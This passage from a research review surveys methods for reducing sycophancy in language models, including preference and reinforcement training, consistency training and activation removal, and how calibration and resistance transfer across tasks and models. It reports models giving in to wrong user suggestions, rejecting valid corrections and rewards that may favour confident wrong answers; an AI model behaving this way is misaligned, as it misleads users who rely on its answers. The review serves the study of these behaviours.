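$$\text{confidence} = \hat\rho^{\,0.3}\, e^{-0.7\,\text{entropy}}$$

Next, they write a user's counterargument. It supports a wrong answer if the model was right and the right answer if the model was wrong. For each conversation there are five possible replies, from insisting on the original answer ($r_1$) through a neutral reply ($r_3$) to full agreement with the user ($r_5$). The model's confidence determines which replies count as better:

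| Confidence in the original answer | Better replies | Worse replies |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ | $r_4$, $r_5$ |
| Middle third | $r_2$, $r_3$, $r_4$ | $r_1$, $r_5$ |
| Bottom third | $r_3$, $r_4$, $r_5$ | $r_1$, $r_2$ |

Pairing each better reply with each worse one gives six training pairs per conversation for DPO. The ranking does not depend on which answer is correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 20 samples, its entropy is zero and its confidence is probably in the top third. AFICE then trains it to defend that answer against a user who is right.

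Zhao, Deng and colleagues trained two models on academic questions and tested them on maths, logic, common sense and a set of other reasoning tasks. Their score averages accuracy over two situations, one in which the model starts out right and the user argues for a wrong answer, and one in which the model starts out wrong and the user argues for the right answer. A model that never changes its answer scores about 0.5, as does one that always gives in. Before this training, Llama 3 8B was close to that level on logic (0.50) and common sense (0.51). Training with AFICE raised these scores to 0.75 and 0.71, so the model must have become better at telling good objections from bad ones. The gain on maths was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.65.

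The quality of the confidence estimate made a large difference. When Zhao, Deng and colleagues used P(True) to rank the replies, Llama's score for common sense was only 0.56. They also report that AFICE's estimate had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than four alternatives. But they measured both on questions without an argument, and do not report whether the fine-tuned model's confidence is calibrated after a user objects.

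### A reward for becoming more certain

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to guide a model's reasoning. Its method, SMART, first searches through many lines of reasoning. At each step it follows the smallest set of next tokens whose combined probability exceeds 90%, so it explores more branches when the model is unsure. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning on the reasoning it collected.

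Each reasoning step earns a reward equal to the drop in the entropy of the model's distribution over answers, and a correct final answer earns 1. If a step moves the model from an even split between two answers to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 and the step earns 0.53.

Beigi and colleagues want these rewards to measure progress towards the right answer. But the entropy they use as a proxy also falls when a model becomes surer of a wrong one. Adding up the rewards over a whole line of reasoning shows the problem. With $H_0$ for the entropy at the start, $H_T$ for the entropy at the end and $y$ for correctness, the total is

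$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(H_{t-1}-H_t) + y = H_0 - H_T + y.$$

SMART thus gives a wrong answer reached with complete certainty one point more than one reached with an even split between two options, though it also normalises the step rewards, which changes the exact amounts. RLCR does the opposite, giving −1 for a wrong answer at full confidence and −0.25 for one at 50%. SMART's formula suggests that it would push models towards overconfidence on questions they get wrong, though the reward for correctness could offset this by making wrong answers rarer.

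When a user challenged right answers, SMART raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 13.2% to 59.6%, slightly above the 57.8% the model reached with no challenge. It raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 18.3% to 50.2%. The trained models still accepted 65% to 80% of users' valid corrections, compared with 27% to 47% for models fine-tuned on the kind of synthetic data that Wei and colleagues introduced.

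Beigi and colleagues don't report calibration in their main results. Another group later compared methods and found that SMART reduced sycophancy less than the original paper reported. After SMART training, the small model SmolLM3 3B changed 17% of its answers when a user stated an opinion, down from 23%, but the difference was not statistically significant. This group had to depart from the published method in several ways, so its result doesn't refute the original one.

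### The Bayesian Truth Serum reward

The same group proposes a reward that can be calculated without knowing the right answers. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for getting honest survey answers. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer it. An answer scores higher if it is more common than respondents predicted.

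Here the respondents are 64 replies from one model to the same prompt, which contains a true-or-false question and a user's opinion. Each reply gives an answer and a predicted percentage of people who would say "true". For a reply with answer $k$, the reward is

$$r = \ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of the 64 replies with answer $k$, $\bar y_k$ the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, and $y_j$ this reply's own prediction for answer $j$. The first term is the information score and the second the prediction score.

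Suppose the user says that a false claim is true, and 60% of the replies still answer "false", although every reply predicted that only 45% would. "False" is then more common than predicted and gets an information score of ln(0.60/0.45), or 0.29, while "true" gets ln(0.40/0.55), or −0.32. Every reply has the same prediction score, −0.05, so training favours "false". If every reply had instead predicted 75%, "false" would have been less common than predicted, and training would have favoured the user's answer. The predictions therefore have to become accurate before the reward works as intended.

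Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and in a large enough group, a model receives a lower average reward for repeating the user's view than for reporting its own belief, though that belief can still be wrong. If all 64 replies give the same wrong answer and predict it with certainty, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

In a test with 100 questions, the share of SmolLM3's answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The synthetic data of Wei and colleagues did slightly better, at 1%, and took about one eightieth of the computation, but it requires correct answers. Four other small models showed no significant improvement on the same measure.

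The prediction score is a proper scoring rule, so this method does train a stated probability while a user is suggesting an answer. But that probability is the model's estimate of how many people would say "true", not its confidence in being right, and the reward compares the estimate with the model's own 64 replies. Mytsyk and colleagues did not measure the calibration of the model's confidence or of its predictions, and they list the calibration of its predictions as future work.

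They did test the parts of the reward separately. The table shows the changes for SmolLM3, in percentage points, when the prompt asked for an answer but no prediction.

| Reward | Answers that change with the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correctness, using right answers | −18 | +17 |

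Rewarding the information score alone did nothing to keep the predictions accurate, and the model ended up giving nearly the same answer to everything. The third row matters more for training confidence. The prediction score doesn't depend on which answer a reply gives, yet rewarding it made the model much less likely to follow the user, even when the prompt no longer asked for a prediction.

Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, but they offer two guesses. The training prompt itself may have discouraged agreement by telling the model that it would earn a reward for answers more common than expected. Rewarding good predictions may also have indirectly rewarded the majority answer, because replies with that answer tended to make better predictions. Each experiment was run only once, so the result may also be partly due to chance. If the effect is real, training only the stated number could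 also make a model more resistant to suggestions. The run with fixed answers in the design above would test that directly, using a number for how likely the answer is to be right.

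## Does resistance stop a model from learning from users who are right?

Training a model to resist users often makes it reject valid corrections too, if the training covers only users who are wrong. The size of this effect varies a lot between models and tasks, and also including users who are right in the training usually reduces it. How much the effect matters depends on how often users are right.

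### How far should a suggestion move the model?

Suppose a model gives option A a 70% chance of being right and options B, C and D 10% each. The user says B. Users name the right option with probability $r$ and otherwise pick one of the three wrong options at random. If B is right, the chance that the user says B is $r$. If another option is right, it is $(1-r)/3$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{B is right} \mid \text{user says B}) = \frac{0.1\,r}{0.1\,r + 0.9\,(1-r)/3}.$$

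| How often users are right ($r$) | A | B | C and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 0% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 75% | 3% |

At $r = 0.25$, users are guessing among four options, so their suggestions carry no information. When $r$ is between 0.25 and 0.7, the model should keep answer A but lower its confidence. The model can therefore learn from a suggestion while still resisting it. A test that only counts changed answers would not detect this.

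A model trained only on wrong suggestions learns that $r$ is 0, so it should rule out whatever the user names and become surer of A. Consistency training with randomly chosen suggestions corresponds to $r = 0.25$ on four-option questions, where ignoring the user is correct. Africa and Mani trained models only on users who were right, and those models made the opposite mistake by becoming sycophantic.

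A model that ignores users who are right 90% of the time stays at 70% accuracy, when it could reach 90% by copying them. Its calibration error over all suggestions would still be zero, because it reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time overall. But its answer is right 98% of the time when the user agrees and 19% of the time when the user suggests something else. The model loses discrimination because it reports 70% in both cases.

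However, $r$ alone does not determine how strongly a suggestion supports an answer, because users may share the same misconception. If every mistaken user picks B whenever B is wrong, a suggestion of B is weaker evidence. At $r = 0.9$, it raises the probability of B only to 50%, and at $r = 0.5$, it leaves that probability unchanged.

### Training a model only to resist

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured unsupported yielding, which is dropping a right answer when the user pushes back without new information, and rational updating, which is correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. The pushback named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", while the evidence was a reference note supporting the right answer.

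The study used DPO to train four small open models. One version of the training data taught a model to keep correct answers when challenged, another taught it to accept notes, and a third combined the two. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Yielding, resistance only | Updating, resistance only | Yielding, both | Updating, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
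| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On true-or-false claims, resistance training prevented more valid corrections than capitulations. On obscure facts, it reduced capitulations and increased valid corrections, so the loss of valid corrections is not inevitable. One plausible reason for the loss is that the resistance data contains only conversations in which the first answer was right, so a model can fit them perfectly by never changing its answer.

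Across all four models and four datasets, resistance training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations, but at least one measure of updating got worse in 9 of those 12. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3 8B, which yielded more often after the training. Some of the declines in updating were very small. The misconceptions test has only 120 questions, so a 1.4-point drop there is about one answer. Training on both kinds of data still improved one behaviour and worsened another in 7 of 16 combinations. Supervised fine-tuning gave similar counts, 9 of 13 and 6 of 16.

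The notes in this experiment always supported the right answer. Ma and colleagues did not test users who are right but offer no reason. When they presented the same notes as something the user thinks, all four untrained models corrected fewer of their mistakes. The average for Gemma 3 4B, for example, fell from 59.8% to 44.7%.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found the same conflict in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. Models trained only to resist wrong persuasion did poorly at accepting right persuasion, and vice versa. Their remedy, persuasion-balanced training, trains models on both kinds of example.

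Training on both correct and incorrect suggestions could teach a model to weigh how likely it considers each answer, which is part of what Bayes' rule requires. A model that gives its own answer 70% and the user's 10% needs evidence that favours the user's answer by a factor of seven before it switches, but at 40% and 30% a factor of 1.33 is enough. The model can therefore become more selective about which suggestions it accepts without knowing anything about the user, though it would still reject a correct suggestion when it is very sure of a wrong answer.

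*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) also trains on misleading and corrective persuasion together, and reports gains in both robustness and openness to correction. Its headline result measures only robustness: Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy under misleading persuasion about safety rose from 4.21% to 76.54%.

### Rewarding resistance and evidence separately

A single reward for good answers does not distinguish a model that ignores pressure from one that ignores everything. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the reward. It pairs each question with two texts that support opposite positions, and adds a claim from an authority who always takes the same side. The model should give the same reply with and without the authority's claim, but different replies for the two texts.

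Let $b$ be the reply to a text without any pressure and $y$ the reply to the same text with pressure. A separate model estimates whether one reply contradicts or implies the other, which gives two rewards:

$$R_{\text{pressure}} = 1 - P(b \text{ and } y \text{ contradict}), \qquad R_{\text{evidence}} = P(b \text{ implies } y).$$

Because $b$ changes with the text, a model can't score well by always defending the same position. Three other terms reward factual correctness and taking the side the text supports, and penalise hedging and agreeing with the authority.

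Removing the reward terms one at a time shows that they have different effects. Without the pressure reward, Llama 3.1 8B's replies drifted much more as pressure increased (0.155 instead of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1), but agreement with the text hardly changed. Without the evidence reward, agreement with the text fell by about half, from 0.182 to 0.093, and drift rose only to 0.048.

The improvement over the untrained models is less impressive. Llama's drift was already 0.030 before training, and across seven models, the average share of factual replies that kept their position under pressure rose only from 96.1% to 97.2%. The exact figures may be unreliable, because one published score is −0.78 even though the formula defines it as an average probability, which can't be negative. On a separate test in which users suggested wrong answers, Llama's sycophancy rate fell more clearly, from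 71.5% to 55.0%.

This method makes the strong assumption that any claim made without a reason is pressure, including "As a doctor, you should agree with me", and aims for such claims to have no effect. A doctor who explains the pharmacology is supplying evidence, but a doctor who is right and gives no reason has no more influence than a stranger who is guessing.

### Removing agreement from inside a model

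In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to find and remove the part that produces agreement in each of five reward models. They took the average difference in activations between replies that agreed with a user's suggestion and replies that didn't, then removed that direction from the activations.

Averaged over the five models and four datasets, wrong suggestions overturned right judgements 38% of the time, down from 44%, while right suggestions corrected wrong judgements 27% of the time, down from 51%. In the worst case, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI tested on maths questions, corrections fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, and the model gave in to wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%).

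Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on $r$. Let $a$ be the accuracy without suggestions, $h$ the share of wrong answers that a right suggestion corrects and $c$ the share of right answers that a wrong suggestion overturns. If users' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, suggestions change accuracy by

$$r(1-a)h - (1-r)\,a\,c.$$

The next table applies this to the average rates, with an assumed accuracy of 70%.

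| How often users are right | Effect of suggestions, original | Effect after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −31 points | −27 points |
| 0.5 | −8 points | −9 points |
| 0.9 | +11 points | +5 points |

Removing the direction helps only if users are right less than about 35% of the time. A test with only wrong suggestions would still show a four-point improvement.

The intervention fails because these models represent agreement with right users and agreement with wrong users in much the same way. When Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart, its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Removing this direction from a reward model could also make a chat model trained with it less willing to accept valid corrections, because it would get less reward for doing so.

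In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found the same thing in chat models. In each of two small models, they set to zero 1,000 weights selected using only examples in which the model gave in to a user. The models then gave in less, with little harm to their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers repeated the selection with examples about reliable sources instead of users, about a third of the weights were the same. When they repeated it with new samples of the original kind, 70% to 85% were the same. This suggests that the mechanisms for deferring to users and to reliable sources overlap only in part.

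Ma and colleagues report an even larger overlap. On the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most important for yielding were also among the 50 most important for updating. But they measured both behaviours against a conversation with no second message, so some of the shared neurons may simply respond to the user writing again.

Current large models show a similar link in their behaviour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave models an answer that contradicted their own and was right in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore rejected many valid corrections, while Sonnet 5 must have accepted nearly all the wrong answers from the trusted source.

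Such a comparison could just reflect how sure each model was of its first answer. But instructions to be less sycophantic made the same model less responsive to other sources as well as to the user, even though they mentioned only the user. The drops in responsiveness to the user and to other sources were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four large models.

The trade-off also depends on how much the model may write before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* counts both the wrong answers a model corrects and the right answers it abandons. It suggests that an objection with no content can prompt a model to find its own mistake if it has room to reason. The model then benefits from rechecking its answer, even if the user knows nothing about the question.

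### When a model should ignore the user

The case for strict invariance is strongest on public questions, where a user's opinion rarely adds anything new. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses such questions and excludes prompts that contain new evidence. Its score measures how much the belief expressed in a reply changes per unit of change in the user's belief, with both in log-odds and the result multiplied by 100. In August 2026 it was about 0 for Claude Fable 5 and 28 for GLM-5.2 in ordinary conversation. At a score of 28, a user who goes from 50% to 90% sure would move the reply from 50% to about 65%. A low score on these questions is good, but it doesn't show whether the model would accept a valid correction.

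Bare assertions are also easy to abuse, because anyone can claim to be a doctor or repeat a claim. In the example with $r = 0.5$, one suggestion triples the odds of B relative to A, from 1:7 to 3:7. A model that treated a repetition as new evidence would triple them again, to 9:7, and switch to B even though the user had given no new evidence.

Invariance also helps when users want an independent opinion, such as a student asking whether an answer is right or an engineer who wants a calculation checked. Someone who believes B will usually become more confident if the model also answers B. If the model gave that answer partly because the user suggested it, the user has counted the same opinion twice.

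The case for updating is strongest when the user has information the model lacks, such as a symptom, an error message or news of an event after the model's training. Botas and colleagues give the example of a patient who changes their mind after a doctor's diagnosis, which isn't sycophantic. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* warns that a model which rejects valid corrections risks critical errors in fields like healthcare and finance. A hospital's or company's system may also have a record of who the user is and how often they have been right, so it could include an estimate of $r$ in the prompt.

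Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models already follow more accurate sources more often when told how often each source was right on previous questions. They did not test whether the models adjusted by the right amount. They also argue that an update should count as justified if the evidence supported it at the time, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. If users are right 90% of the time, switching from A to B is justified, although A will turn out to be right in 19% of such cases. A benchmark that counts every switch away from a right answer as a failure would penalise the model in those cases.

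Many conversations fall between these cases because the model has no good estimate of $r$. It can keep its answer, lower its confidence somewhat and ask for the user's reasons, which it can check. The experiments on resistance and updating give little guidance on how far its confidence should fall, since they mostly score answers or positions. BASIL trains stated probabilities, but towards a target that leaves out the user's opinion.

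## How far do the gains carry over to new tasks, new suggestions and other models?

Calibration training also makes a model's confidence more accurate on new subjects, but usually still much less accurate than on the kinds of questions it trained on. Training a model to resist suggestions works well against some other kinds of pressure and hardly at all against others. Most experiments measure either a model's confidence when no one suggests an answer or its answers when someone does, so there is little direct evidence on how far calibration under suggestions carries over.

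### New subjects and question formats

In an early test of transfer, Kapoor and colleagues trained predictors of correctness on graded answers. The training data contained almost no social science, yet the predictors did about as well on social science as on other subjects. The researchers also trained predictors on multiple-choice answers and tested them on open-ended ones, and the reverse. The version that combined LoRA with a prompt did almost as well on the new format as on the one it was trained on. Moving from multiple-choice to open-ended answers was harder, and the probe on an unchanged model failed at it. On questions with no known answer, the LoRA version gave lower confidence than untrained methods did.

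Later results are less encouraging. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes and separate assessor models improved calibration on familiar tasks, but the gains did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions from outside the training data. The assessors' estimates also clustered around 0.5, so they barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Kapoor and colleagues trained on 16 datasets, and that variety may explain part of the difference.

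The confidence that a model states in its reply shows a similar loss. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked each training question several times and recorded how often the model gave its most common answer. They looked up how accurate answers with that level of agreement really were, and trained the model to state that accuracy as its confidence. The lookup was important. GPT-4.1 mini had an ECE of 4 to 8 points on the trained subjects with it, and 23 to 40 when it learned to state the raw agreement. (With users' suggestions in the prompt, developers would need a new lookup, because a model that always gives in agrees with itself perfectly.)

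The training covered academic questions, school maths and trivia, and the new subjects were common misconceptions, medicine and law. The table compares the results with those of two reinforcement learning methods described earlier. ECE is in percentage points, and the first row averages three datasets on each side.

| Method | Model | ECE, trained subjects | ECE, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 59 → 6 | 22 → 19 |
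| RLCR | Qwen2.5 7B | 53 → 3 | 40 → 21 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Qwen3 8B | 34 → 9 | 47 → 18 |

With all three methods, the trained models are off by around 20 points on new subjects. The models and datasets differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but in every row the trained model is at least twice as far off on new subjects as on familiar ones.

On the misconception questions, training made GPT-4.1 mini's calibration worse, raising its ECE from 10 to 18 points. This may be because these questions were easier for it than the training questions. On the training subjects, the untrained model mostly reported a confidence of 85% to 95%. Its ECE on school maths was 75 points, so it must have been right only about 10% to 20% of the time there. If it was equally confident on the misconception questions, an ECE of 10 points means it was right about 80% of the time or more. Training on hard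 questions would then have taught it to lower its confidence in general, leaving it underconfident on easier ones. Its AUROC still rose from 0.67 to 0.73, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, even though the overall level was wrong.

Two other experiments test narrower shifts. *CALIBER* reports that training on maths improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but it treats a third set of factual questions as a more extreme shift, to be interpreted separately. The MTCal probe worked on science and search questions after training on trivia, though all three kinds of question have short factual answers.

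### New ways of asking for confidence

Steyvers and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number. They also showed it two questions and asked which one it was more likely to get right. Someone who can give 90% confidence for one question and 60% for another should find the comparison easy, so we might expect training on either task to help with the other.

Training GPT-4.1 mini on comparisons alone did not improve its stated confidence on the new subjects. Its average ECE stayed the same, and its AUROC fell by 0.02. Training on single questions did not improve its comparisons either. The unchanged ECE is unsurprising, because the comparison task never shows the model a number. AUROC's failure to improve is harder to explain, because the model had learned to rank questions but still did not rank its own answers better when it gave them numbers.

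Training on both tasks together lowered the average ECE on the new subjects to about 14 points, compared with 19 after single-question training, and raised the AUROC by 0.03. Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence improved similarly, but its comparisons were slightly worse than after comparison training alone.

This is a reason not to rely on a single way of asking for confidence when users suggest answers. Suppose a model learns to add a percentage to each answer, and a user then objects and asks "How sure are you now?" This question comes at a different point in the conversation and refers to an answer the model may have just changed. Training the model to give accurate percentages with its answers may not make its reply to this question accurate. A training set could include both kinds of request, along with questions about which of several answers the user should check first.

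### New kinds of pressure

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo only on prompts in which the user suggests an answer, then tested it on eight other influences. For most of these, the table shows the percentage-point increase in how often the model picked a particular wrong option. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it shows the percentage of answers that changed. They trained the control model on its own answers to prompts without suggestions.

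| Influence | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Solved example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| "Are you sure?" after a right answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square next to an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Misleading outcomes of earlier bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer placed in the model's own turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
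| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The average over the eight new influences fell from 43 to 27, compared with 38 for the control. The result for "Are you sure?" is encouraging because that message comes after the answer and names no alternative, unlike anything in the training data.

The training may have failed when the prompt contained an argument because the model can copy the argument's faulty steps as well as its conclusion. It may have failed on option order because there is no extra text for the model to learn to ignore. The training also did little to stop the model from defending a wrong answer in its own turn. This matters for confidence because a model that has just given in to a user is in much the same position, with a wrong answer of its own to explain.

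The training also did not make the model more consistent in general. Chua and colleagues rephrased each question ten times and measured the entropy of the answers, which was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

Training on suggestions in 64 paraphrases and at different places in the prompt reduced the effect of the new influences by 37% on average, compared with 20% when the suggestions had a single wording. Training on answers without written reasoning still reduced the effect by 30% when the model reasoned in writing.

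Gupta and colleagues found weaker transfer with less varied data. They trained two small models with four consistency methods, always putting the suggestion before the question, and tested them on five other influences. BCT reduced the effect of these influences by only 0.05 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. Rate matching transferred best on both models, although much of its lead on Gemma 2 2B came from the model's tendency to answer D.

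Moving the same suggestion to another place in the prompt was enough to undo much of the training's effect. When the suggestion came at the very end, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the capitulation they were meant to prevent, and BCT made Llama worse than before. The greater strength of late suggestions doesn't fully explain this, because among suggestions that had swayed the original Llama about equally often, ACT removed 82% of the effect when they came before the answer options and 17% when they came after. The training still worked well with new wordings as long as the suggestion came before the options. Rate matching on Llama depended much less on position than the other methods did.

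Training BCT with suggestions in four different places in the prompt made it work on suggestions at the end too, but on Llama this halved its effect on suggestions at the start.

The gains may be narrow partly because training leaves the mechanism behind capitulation in place. Gupta and colleagues had identified a small set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry a suggestion to the answer. After training, they reset these heads to the values they have without a suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, a similar share to that in the original models. For ACT and attention matching, most of the improvement came from earlier layers. The methods apparently weaken what reaches these heads, so a suggestion in an unfamiliar place can still reach them.

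The resistance to wrong suggestions did carry over to right ones, which developers wouldn't want. Right suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, or slightly more, even on the same questions. Gupta and colleagues tried to prevent this by using the correct answers to choose BCT's training targets. The models then kept more of their response to right suggestions, but they also resisted wrong ones less.

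Mohsin and colleagues trained models to resist claims from authorities and tested them on a benchmark with other kinds of pressure. All five models adopted suggested wrong answers less often, by 16 or 17 percentage points. Gains this uniform call for some caution, and some of the reported rates, such as 78.1%, are impossible with one answer to each of the 200 questions they are supposed to cover. The rate at which models gave in after "Are you sure?" fell by at most 4 points, but no model had started above about 6%, so there was little to improve. Emotional appeals about matters of opinion swayed the models about as much as before, and the models accepted a user's framing of a problem just as readily.

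The larger experiments by Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues provide less evidence about new kinds of pressure, because both tested sycophancy on new questions but with the same kind of suggestion as in training.

### Why one test can mislead

Tests of current frontier models show that resistance to one kind of pressure is a poor predictor of resistance to another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, nine of them with little or no reasoning. Each model judged whether the behaviour in 240 short stories was morally wrong. A scripted user then either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the verdict without giving another one. A control conversation repeated the question without either message.

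The table gives the increase in changed verdicts over the control, in percentage points.

| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite | User mildly disputes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Ten of the models ranked similarly across different wordings of an opinion (average correlation 0.82) and across different wordings of a dispute (0.88). The average correlation between opinions and disputes was −0.01. Sonnet 4.6 would look almost immune and GPT-5 mini would look like the weakest of the four in a test that used only opinions, but Haiku 4.5 would rank last in a test with disputes.

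A developer who trains and tests a model on stated opinions could be misled in the same way. But Huang and Zhang compared finished models, so their result does not rule out that training against one kind of pressure can help with the other, as it did in the experiment by Chua and colleagues.

The correlation between opinions and disputes also depends on the answer format. It rose to 0.65 when the models had to answer yes or no, but pressure also made many models answer "no" more often, whatever the question. The correlation was 0.34 when only the phrasing in which a changed verdict means "yes" was counted. The same bias could distort P(True). If pressure pushes a model towards "false", its confidence would fall for right and wrong answers alike.

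How easily a model gives in also depends on the task. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-5 mini hardly gave in to opinions, while Haiku 4.5 changed its answer far more often than on the moral questions. Because these problems have right answers, Huang and Zhang could also tell whether a model was correcting a mistake or just giving in. When given a confident opinion, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, mostly because it redid the calculation. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16 points more often than wrong ones.

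Huang and Zhang did not measure confidence, but this difference affects how confidence should move when a model changes its answer. Sonnet 4.6's new answer is often better than its old one and should then get more confidence, whereas Haiku 4.5's should usually get less. A correction that lowers confidence after every change of answer could therefore work for Haiku 4.5 and fail for Sonnet 4.6.

### Other models

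Developers can carry a training recipe over to another model by repeating the same steps with that model's own answers. Consistency training carries over fairly well in this way. Irpan and colleagues used the same two methods on five Google models, and Han and colleagues used theirs on models from three developers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that four variants left general accuracy close to its original level on five models.

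The best training method can still differ between models. Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, pairing each model's reply to the clean prompt with its reply to the prompt containing the suggestion. This was extremely effective for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, but was the worst method for Gemini 2.5 Flash. How a model behaves before training matters too. In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic, although it usually reduced other kinds of misbehaviour.

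Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gains last through further training by giving their models 125 more steps on ordinary instructions. All the trained models became more likely to follow suggestions again, but so did the original models. On Gemma, the methods lost 19% to 45% of their gains, but no clear loss remained after subtracting the original model's increase.

A trained predictor can even judge answers from a model it never learned from. Kapoor and colleagues found that a predictor built on Mistral 7B separated LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than LLaMA-2's own predictor did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted their own correctness, including with Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), probes on a different model did about as well as probes on the model itself in maths. The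 same was true on factual questions for two of three models.

This would help with closed models, because another model could supply the confidence estimate. That model could also judge the answer without seeing the user's suggestion. But part of the success may come from the same questions being hard for different models. An estimate of difficulty doesn't change when a user talks a model into a wrong answer, and none of these three studies tested that case.

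The next table lists the models behind the main results. "Suggestions" includes other forms of pressure from the user.

| Result | Models | Suggestions in the test | Calibration measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors of Kapoor and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B | No | Yes |
| Stated confidence, Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 70B | No | Yes |
| RLCR | Qwen2.5 7B | No | Yes |
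| CalibSFT | Qwen3 8B | No | Yes |
| BCT, Chua and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | No |
| BCT and ACT, Irpan and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 27B, Gemma 3 4B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | No |
| On-policy training, Han and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Nemotron 30B, gpt-oss-20b | Yes | No |
| Four consistency methods, Gupta and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | No |
| Split reward, Mohsin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Yes | No |
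| BASIL | Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Only agreement with Bayes' rule |
| MTCal | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes, for a probe |

Only MTCal combines user pressure with a measurement of calibration against the truth. Most of the models in the table are small and at least a year old. The frontier models that Huang and Zhang tested still differ widely in how they respond to users, but Huang and Zhang didn't fine-tune them, so the tests don't show whether any of these recipes would work on such models.
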